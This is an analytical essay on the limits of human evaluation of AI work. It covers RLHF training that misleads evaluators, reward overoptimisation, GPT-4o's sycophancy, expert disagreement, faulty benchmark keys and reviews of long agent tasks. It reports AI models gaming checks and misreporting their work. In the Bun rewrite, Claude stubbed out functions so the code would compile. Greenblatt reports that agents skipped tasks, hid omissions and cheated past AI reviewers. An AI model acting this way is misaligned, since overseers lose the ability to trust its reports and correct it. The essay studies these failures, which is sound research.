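|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training barely increased how often the model's answers were correct, but people approved of them more. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 59% of the story questions, which is worse than chance and suggests systematic error rather than carelessness. The evaluators were still trying after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after it, and on the programs they spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

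The programs show how this can happen. Before training, the model's faulty programs usually failed the evaluator's first test. After training, some passed every test the evaluator wrote, although the model had not seen those tests. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests for the problem, compared with 58% for the original model's program. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. On the stories, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

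These results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's training code and found that it cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before the model received them. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that this followed earlier work in which human judges hadn't had the whole story either, but the published paper doesn't mention it.

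Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the stories, with the general reward, a newer model and the full text. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human study. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the programming training. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

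Their criticism is convincing, and the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading on tasks where they could have learned to be right. But the evaluators did have the stories and their mistakes were real, so the experiment still shows that people given three minutes can do very badly on outputs that training has selected for plausibility. The correction also suggests when to expect such outputs. If the model can find the right answer and the reward depends on it, training rewards honesty. If the model can't find the answer, or the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can only make the answers sound more convincing. Here the cause was a coding error, but the same thing would happen without one if the task were too hard for the people supplying the reward.

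### Why optimisation pressure moves the failure point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimisation an imperfect reward can take before it does harm. In the simplest version of their experiment, called best-of-n, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. They expressed the pressure as a distance, d, which is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the selected responses have moved from what the starting model would normally write. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

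KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, and d = √KL

They found that the true reward of the selected responses, counted from the starting model's average, follows a simple curve:

R(d) = d(a − bd)

The parameter a reflects how much selection helps at first, and b reflects how quickly errors in the reward model reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). After that, it falls even though the reward model's scores keep rising. At d = a/b, the gain is gone. The values below use a = 1 and b = 0.25 for illustration.

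| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With a worse reward model, the peak comes much sooner. If b is 0.5 instead of 0.25, true reward peaks at about six responses and reaches half the height. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses then gives a worse result than taking the first one.

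Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, d(a − b ln d). Larger reward models gave better results, and so did training them on more comparisons. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, with true reward peaking at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two small models, but it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will exploit its judge sooner under the same pressure.

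The fall in true reward also suggests what kind of error the reward model made. Suppose its score is the true quality plus random noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Selecting for higher scores then raises true quality half as much as it raises the score, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can't make true quality fall. Since it did fall, the reward model must have had errors of another kind. For instance, it may have consistently overrated some feature of bad responses, which stronger selection could make more common.

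The experiment replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work, because collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much. It treated this model's verdicts as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. The formula therefore describes the gap between a judge and an imperfect copy of that judge. The gap between the judge and the truth matters more for a safety plan, but the experiment set that gap to zero by definition. It is reasonable to expect a formula of the same shape for that gap, because people also have consistent weaknesses that selection can find. However, this work doesn't provide values of a and b for a human reviewer.

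Later studies have extended the result without closing that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the output, so a model again replaced human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons, so developers can't use their formula to calculate how many extra human labels would allow a given amount of further training.

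A reviewer's error rate therefore holds only for the amount of selection in use when it was measured. If a developer trains for longer against the same judgements, or picks from more candidates, it has to measure the error rate again.

### Approval outside the laboratory

In April 2025, a worse model won ChatGPT users' approval without needing superhuman ability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

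OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, but none of them tracked sycophancy specifically. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The release was complete on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

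The votes probably recorded accurately what users liked at the moment of voting, but OpenAI wanted to know whether the replies were good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had also overruled better evaluators, so the episode doesn't show that people were unable to spot the problem. OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative concerns like theirs block a release. Its explanation of the cause was an early assessment of several changes made at once, and it published no error rate for users' votes. The case therefore shows that approval can mislead at modest capability, but not how often.

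A model can also persuade people by arguing with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

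The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-checker rated inaccurate.

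The study doesn't show that AI systems can now persuade any evaluator of anything, because its participants were neither asked nor paid to find errors. Policy proposals also usually have no correct answer, so a change of opinion usually can't be counted as an error. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. An auditor with a day to spend, access to sources and instructions to look for faults is in a much stronger position, but the study didn't test any such auditors.

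The study implies that a reviewer shouldn't rely on her sense of whether a system is truthful, particularly when it can make more claims than she can verify. Developers could limit how much a system may write in defence of its answers and require sources that the reviewer can check. No one has yet tested whether shorter messages would make people better at spotting false claims or just harder to persuade. The AI systems in the study were also told to persuade, which a model under review normally isn't, though training on approval can also push it towards persuasion.

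### Answers that somebody already knows

Every error rate in these experiments comes from comparing the judge's answers with a better-informed source. For the stories, that source was three to five readers without a time limit. For the programs, it was an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who had taken their time. For the hidden bugs, it was the contractor who had inserted them. The experiments can therefore show where hurried or less expert people do worse than careful and better-informed ones, but not where the careful people start to fail, which is what a developer working at the limits of expert ability most needs to know.

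Planting flaws partly solves this difficulty, because the person who plants a flaw knows about it even if nobody can judge the rest of the work. But planted flaws differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than the natural bugs in their collection. The natural bugs were easier because a person had already caught every one of them. Any collection of known natural flaws has this bias. Suppose a model's code contains 100 serious flaws and people have found 60. A new reviewer who catches 90% of those 60 appears to miss one flaw in ten, but if she can't catch any of the other 40, she catches only 54 of the 100.

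A developer can reduce the bias by planting flaws that resemble the model's own mistakes, and by rechecking old outputs when new tools or later accidents reveal what reviewers missed. Neither method works for a flaw that nobody has imagined yet. Once the best available people can't establish which verdict is right, no one can calculate an error rate, but the developer can still ask several of them separately and see whether they agree.

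## What does disagreement among experts reveal?

Agreement among experts measures reliability (how consistently they reach the same verdict on the same output), not correctness (whether that verdict is right). *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) illustrates the difference with two committees that choose conference papers by counting the references in each. The committees would always agree, but they wouldn't be choosing the best papers.

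To interpret agreement, a developer needs to know how often the experts would agree by chance and how often they agree on work they can judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, p_o, with the rate expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two raters choose the better of two responses, each picks the first response half the time, and they agree on 73% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so the raters are 23 points above chance out of a possible 50, and kappa is 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46.

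Raw agreement is most misleading when one verdict is rare. If two reviewers each approve 95% of outputs at random, without reading any of them, they agree 90.5% of the time and their kappa is zero. In safety checks, one verdict is often rare because serious flaws are uncommon. A developer that reports 90% agreement between its reviewers should also report how often those reviewers approve outputs.

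Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but doesn't use the ground truth. If both raters reversed every verdict, their kappa would stay the same.

### Shared error

When several experts judge an output that has a correct verdict, there are four possible cases:

| | The group's verdict is right | The group's verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | Sound consensus | Shared error |
| Experts disagree | The right side prevailed | The wrong side prevailed |

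A developer without the ground truth can tell whether experts agree about an output, but not whether they are right. When experts disagree, the developer at least knows that someone is wrong and can look again. The developer gets no such warning if the experts all make the same error, which is the extreme form of systematic error.

A little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Suppose two experts give yes-or-no verdicts. They disagree on a share d of the outputs and are both wrong on a share s. Each disagreement contains one wrong verdict out of two, so their average error rate is:

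average error = d/2 + s

With 73% agreement, d is 27%, so the average error rate is at least 13.5%. But s could be anything from zero to 73%, so the error rate could be as high as 86.5%. If we assume that the experts err independently and equally often, then d = 2e(1 − e), and each expert is wrong either about 16% or about 84% of the time. We can safely rule out the higher rate on ordinary work, but not near the failure point, where we don't know whether experts are better than chance.

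*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, similarly warned that it was dangerous to evaluate a model with the same group of labellers who had supplied its training data. A good result would show that the model had learned to satisfy those labellers, but not that their judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

### How much experts normally disagree

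The 73% in the example is close to a real figure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who trained InstructGPT, and 77.3% among a separate group who had produced no training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeller's skill and the difficulty of the comparison. The researchers had designed the task, but they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The models in both studies were weak by current standards, so superhuman outputs can't explain the disagreement.

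Agreement among experienced professionals is not obviously higher. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8% agreement between experts who compared a model's work with a professional's. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because experts could call a tie, and a tie paired with a clear preference counted as half an agreement. The researchers also asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and these experts preferred the model's work in 23% of the new ratings.

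Medicine has larger samples. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to build HealthBench, which tests how well models answer health questions (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met about 77% of the time, and random verdicts at that rate would have split them on about 35% of cases, which gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

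Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases where the question involved no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medicine was ambiguous, and 28.0% where the question lacked context or was badly phrased. This suggests that a developer could reduce some disagreement by giving reviewers more information, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the variation remains unexplained. Some may arise because the same physician would judge a case differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

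The most direct experiments come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees made opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

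| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers comparing responses | 73% | about 0.45, if chance agreement is 50% |
| GDPval experts comparing finished work | 71%, with part credit for ties | not comparable |
| HealthBench physicians applying a criterion | 78% | a little under 0.4 |
| NeurIPS 2014 committees, accept or reject | 74% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS 2021 committees, accept or reject | 77% | 0.34 |
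| NeurIPS 2021 committees, flag for ethics review | 96% | 0.11 |

The kappas are calculated from the published counts and rates. The last row is the most relevant to safety. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. The 96% agreement comes almost entirely from papers that neither set flagged. Reviewers who look for rare problems can therefore appear to agree closely while finding mostly different problems.

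The two committees at NeurIPS sometimes disagreed without either making a mistake. When the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had decided, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In another 45%, the reviewers stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some more serious cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so each paper would have looked like an easy case if the organisers had used only one committee.

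Cortes and Lawrence later compared the 2014 scores with citations, an outside measure of influence. They found essentially no correlation (0.05) between score and citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the same reviewers may judge well at one end of the scale and badly at the other, and an average rate of agreement would hide that.

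A developer shouldn't treat 25% or 30% disagreement as evidence that human evaluation has failed, because experts disagree that often about work by other people and by AI models much less capable than the experts are.

### When experts can't improve an answer

Another possible sign that human evaluation has stopped working is that experts can no longer improve a model's output. If a physician edits a model's diagnosis and the result is no better, perhaps her evaluation of it adds nothing either.

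Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called g-AMIE in 60 simulated consultations. The system questioned patient actors, then drafted a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A physician with at least five years' experience could edit the draft before approving it. Other physicians rated the results. The edits failed to improve the system's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% in which they made the diagnoses worse.

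This is weaker evidence than it seems that the physicians could no longer help, because when the study had them edit drafts by human clinicians, their edits also failed to improve the diagnoses in 80% to 83.3% of scenarios. Most of the failure to improve was therefore unrelated to AI. The failure rates for AI and human drafts differ by 10 to 13 percentage points, or six to eight of the 60 scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues also caution that their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because it didn't reproduce clinicians' normal working conditions.

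Experts may fail to improve an answer because they barely edit it. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors reviewed AI-written answers to patients' questions and edited only 34 of 144, mostly to make them shorter. The other answers may have needed no changes, but one doctor worried that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". A reviewer who starts from a fluent draft may accept a mistaken assumption without noticing, even if she would not have made it when writing the answer herself.

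Comparing a model's answers with an expert's own has a different weakness, which is that it tests who writes better answers rather than whether the expert can evaluate the model's. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports results from HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark, on which the company's product for clinicians scored 59.0 and answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI made both the benchmark and the product, so an independent test would be more convincing. But even if the result is right, a physician who couldn't have written the model's answer may still notice that it recommends a dangerous dose.

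When an expert's revision doesn't raise an answer's score, the answer may already be as good as the scoring can register, the expert may not have tried, or the raters may have missed a real improvement. Human evaluation has failed in the relevant sense only if she tried and could not tell what was wrong. The raters are a particular problem because, near the failure point, they may be no better than the expert at recognising an improvement.

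The sign can also come too late, because an expert who still improves most outputs may already be missing the rare, serious flaws.

A developer could make the test more informative by planting errors in some of the drafts. If physicians correct the planted errors but can't improve the other drafts, those drafts probably had little wrong with them. If they miss the planted errors too, the problem is their judgement. The developer could repeat the test with each new generation of models, using the same kind of cases, equally experienced physicians and the same amount of time. A change between generations would be more informative than one model's result, because editors often fail to improve other people's drafts.

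### Errors in the answer keys

Experts prepare and check the answer keys that are supposed to remove this dependence on their opinions. Recent audits of difficult AI benchmarks suggest that this checking misses many errors.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems in which a model has to change a program's code so that it passes a series of tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently screen each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark for faulty tests and unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that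 the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't ask for.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the 138 problems where faulty tests were most likely to turn up. But the 82 faulty problems it found mean that at least 16% of all 500 were faulty, even after three experts had looked for exactly these kinds of fault. The selection also favoured tests that wrongly reject good code, because they make models fail, which brings the problem to the auditors' attention. Tests that wrongly accept bad code let models pass, so the audit was less likely to include them.

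OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by engineers, five per task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then broken tasks that models passed make up at least 10% of the benchmark, possibly because the tests were too lenient.

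The tests came from the original software projects, whose programmers wrote them to check particular changes, not to judge every possible solution. The experts erred by accepting the tests for a purpose they didn't suit, so neither case is a pure example of experts writing wrong answers.

FrontierMath is closer to an expert-written key, since mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always mean its answer was wrong, but 42% is very high for work by specialists who had time to be careful.

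These audits matter when interpreting error rates from experiments with known answers. If 10% of an answer key's verdicts are wrong, a perfect judge appears to be wrong 10% of the time, while a judge who shares the key writers' errors appears to make no mistakes. As models improve, errors in the key may account for a larger share of the disagreements between a model and the key.

Models' repeated failures led auditors to the faulty SWE-bench Verified tests, and AI-assisted reviews flagged problems in the other two benchmarks. People could then confirm many of the errors, which is easier than finding them. OpenAI notes that better models make such flaws easier to detect. The audits therefore show that several experts can miss many errors, but not that people were unable to understand them.

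### Which patterns would be informative

Disagreement that rises with model capability on a fixed kind of task is the pattern most worth watching for. It needs careful interpretation, though, because judges naturally split more often as two pieces of work become closer in quality. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

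Suppose judges compare a model's output with a professional's, and each judge perceives the difference in quality with some random error. If the true difference is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation, for normally distributed errors), each judge picks the better output 84% of the time, and two judges agree 73% of the time. If the model improves until the difference is a quarter as large, each judge is right 60% of the time and two judges agree only 52% of the time, even though the judges are as skilled as before.

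Expert agreement is more revealing after the model overtakes the professional. If experts can still judge the work, their agreement should recover as the gap in quality widens again, this time in the model's favour. If other evidence shows that the model is now much better but experts still split evenly, they probably can't see the difference. A developer could also avoid the problem by having experts compare pairs of outputs with a known difference, such as an original and a copy with one planted flaw, for each new model.

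The mix of work being judged can also create a false trend in disagreement. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Among papers that received a decision, estimated disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang included withdrawn papers, the rise fell to 0.21 points a year, too small to distinguish from no change, so reviewers had not clearly become less consistent. A developer that sends easy cases to an AI judge and hard ones to people could produce the same false trend in its own records.

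If experts converge when they get more time or evidence, the original review probably gave them too little. But the developer should test this with separate groups, because discussion may bring the members of a group into agreement without bringing them closer to other groups. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers barely rose, from 0.575 before author replies and reviewer discussion to 0.586 afterwards.

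Rising agreement isn't necessarily reassuring either. *APRES* (2026) found that AI reviewers could be more consistent with one another than the NeurIPS committees were, particularly when they came from the same model family. Related models may agree because they have learned the same mistakes. Human reviewers who rely on the same AI assistant could also start to agree because they pick up its mistakes, so a developer should have some reviewers work without it.

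The most useful test would measure both how often reviewers agree and how often they find planted flaws, on the same kind of task and with the same review budget. If agreement falls but reviewers still find the flaws, the outputs have probably become closer in quality. If both fall, the reviewers are losing the ability to judge the work. The most dangerous result would be high agreement with falling detection, because the reviewers would be missing the same flaws and a developer that measured only agreement would see nothing wrong.

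## Can people still evaluate long tasks carried out by AI agents?

In the experiments described so far, people judged something they could read in one sitting, such as an answer, a short program or a conference paper. AI agents now work for hours or days on a single task. An agent is a model that acts in steps, such as searching files or writing and running code, and chooses each step based on the last without waiting for a person. When it finishes, the reviewer has a result, a record of perhaps thousands of steps, and usually a summary the agent wrote.

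### What length adds

Long tasks are hard to evaluate partly because their records take a long time to read, which uses up the review budget. Length also hides choices that the reviewer would want to judge. An agent that analyses data may try five methods and report only the one that gave a good result. An agent that writes software may put in a temporary stand-in for a difficult part and never replace it. The finished work may show no trace of this, so the reviewer has to look for it in the record. If she starts from the agent's summary, the agent she is reviewing has influenced where she looks first.

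Some consequences of an agent's work also appear too late for the review to catch. A program can work on the day it is delivered but prove almost impossible to extend a year later. The reviewer who approves it is predicting how easy it will be to extend, and she won't learn whether she was right until long after the task is finished.

Even a reviewer who reads everything is more likely to approve a flawed result when the task is long. Suppose an agent gets one choice in a hundred seriously wrong, and the reviewer misses one in ten of those errors. Each choice then has a 0.1% chance of being a missed error, and the chance of at least one missed error in a task with n choices is 1 − 0.999^n.

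| Choices in the task | Reviewing time at one minute per choice | Chance that a serious error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 1% |
| 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18% |
| 2,000 | 33 hours | 86% |

She is equally accurate in all three rows. Real errors aren't independent, and agents correct some of their own, so the figures are only illustrative. Several reviewers could save time by dividing the record, but they might then miss errors that show up only when someone compares two distant steps.

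### A million lines of code in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, and people download it over 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and that the job took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't neutral, but his account is unusually detailed.

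The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. At an assumed review speed of 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 1,339 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it. The translation that Sumner finally accepted added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,523 hours to read at the same speed. If he had read for eight hours on each of the 11 days, he would have covered 3.5% of it. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have required 195 people reading 400 lines an hour.

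Sumner used other checks instead of reading the whole translation. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which was in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. On one version of Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the translation only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

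At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught bugs in plausible-looking code that the Rust compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner checked whether these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the code himself with the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

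He also watched the AI work, which let him catch a problem he would have missed by checking only whether the code compiled. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. It also began writing suspiciously long comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

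The translation introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a temporary value. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that grows in blocks, and Claude had set the block size to 64, with a comment that a later phase of the work would supply the right number, but none did. This cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. A reviewer who saw that line on the day Claude wrote it might reasonably have approved it, because the mistake was failing to replace the value later.

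Another regression appeared only in the version that users receive. Claude had translated a line into code that looked almost the same as the original but behaved differently, so an essential step ran in the programmers' test version but was left out of the released one.

The checks continued after Sumner accepted the code. The team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. An automatic tool has also fed unusual inputs to Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret files) 100 billion times, leading to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

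The case is good evidence that a careful engineer can responsibly accept a million lines of code without reading most of them. But the conditions were very favourable. The old program defined what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. When an agent builds something new, there is no old version to match, and somebody has to decide what the tests should be. Nobody knows how many regressions remain unnoticed. The checks were also designed to catch translation mistakes, and a backdoor that an agent hid on purpose could pass every test of normal behaviour.

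### What passing tests leaves out

If tests replace reading, it matters how often work that passes them is good. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured this. METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, hired four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a software project) to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

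Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected solutions were merely verbose or broke a project's style rules. Others passed the tests even though they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had mostly found tests that wrongly rejected good code. METR's result shows that tests also accept bad code, which is more dangerous for a developer that relies on them to decide what people no longer need to read.

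METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was widening, but the trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

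The tasks were also short. The original human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, which a maintainer can read closely in minutes. The study could compare tests with expert judgement because expert review was still practical at that size. Nobody has made the same comparison for a task the size of the Bun translation, and doing so by reading all the code would take thousands of hours.

### Can people follow what an agent did?

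Two experienced researchers have given apparently opposite answers to this question. One of them, Hubinger, took the view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that direct review still works. He accepted that some transcripts were so long and complex that a model's help was very useful, but he attributed this to how much the agent had done and did not think any of it was fundamentally beyond human oversight.

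Hubinger's evidence is his general experience at Anthropic and the easily detected cases of misbehaviour that researchers had found. He reports no test of how many problems reviewers find in long transcripts. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they wouldn't include misbehaviour that a model had hidden well.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research writes that AI systems often exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He found that agents working alone for long periods on very difficult tasks quite commonly cheated without making this clear in their output. He thinks models' ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do good work, particularly where the work is hard to check.

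His examples come mainly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He once asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper's results and try some variations, and it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its output. Such outputs tended to list at length everything the model had done, sometimes with tick marks, and mentioned omissions inconspicuously or not at all. When he asked the model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't.

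Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. They gave him a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work. On harder work, an agent's write-up sometimes convinced them that the agent had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings could be poorly correlated with real progress, partly because agents that cheated achieved less but presented their work better.

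This is one expert's experience, and Greenblatt gives no rates. He says his tasks are harder and less typical than most people's, which makes such problems more common and more visible. He suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed when graders couldn't tell whether they had, and he doesn't think they are deliberately sabotaging his work. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and a quick human look doesn't help much.

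The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hubinger describes what people can understand when they look directly at what a model did, while Greenblatt describes what happens to a user who relies on the output, the write-up and an AI reviewer. Greenblatt could report the skipped work and the cheating only because he eventually recognised them, so these particular failures were within human understanding, as Hubinger would predict.

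Hubinger and Greenblatt differ over how much a model can help people review a long record. Hubinger treats such help as a way to understand transcripts quickly and easily. If Greenblatt is right, it is least reliable on the difficult tasks where reviewers need it most. A reviewer might then approve a bad result because she read only the pages that a mistaken model pointed her to. For a safety plan, that counts as a failure of human evaluation, even if she could have understood every page of the record.

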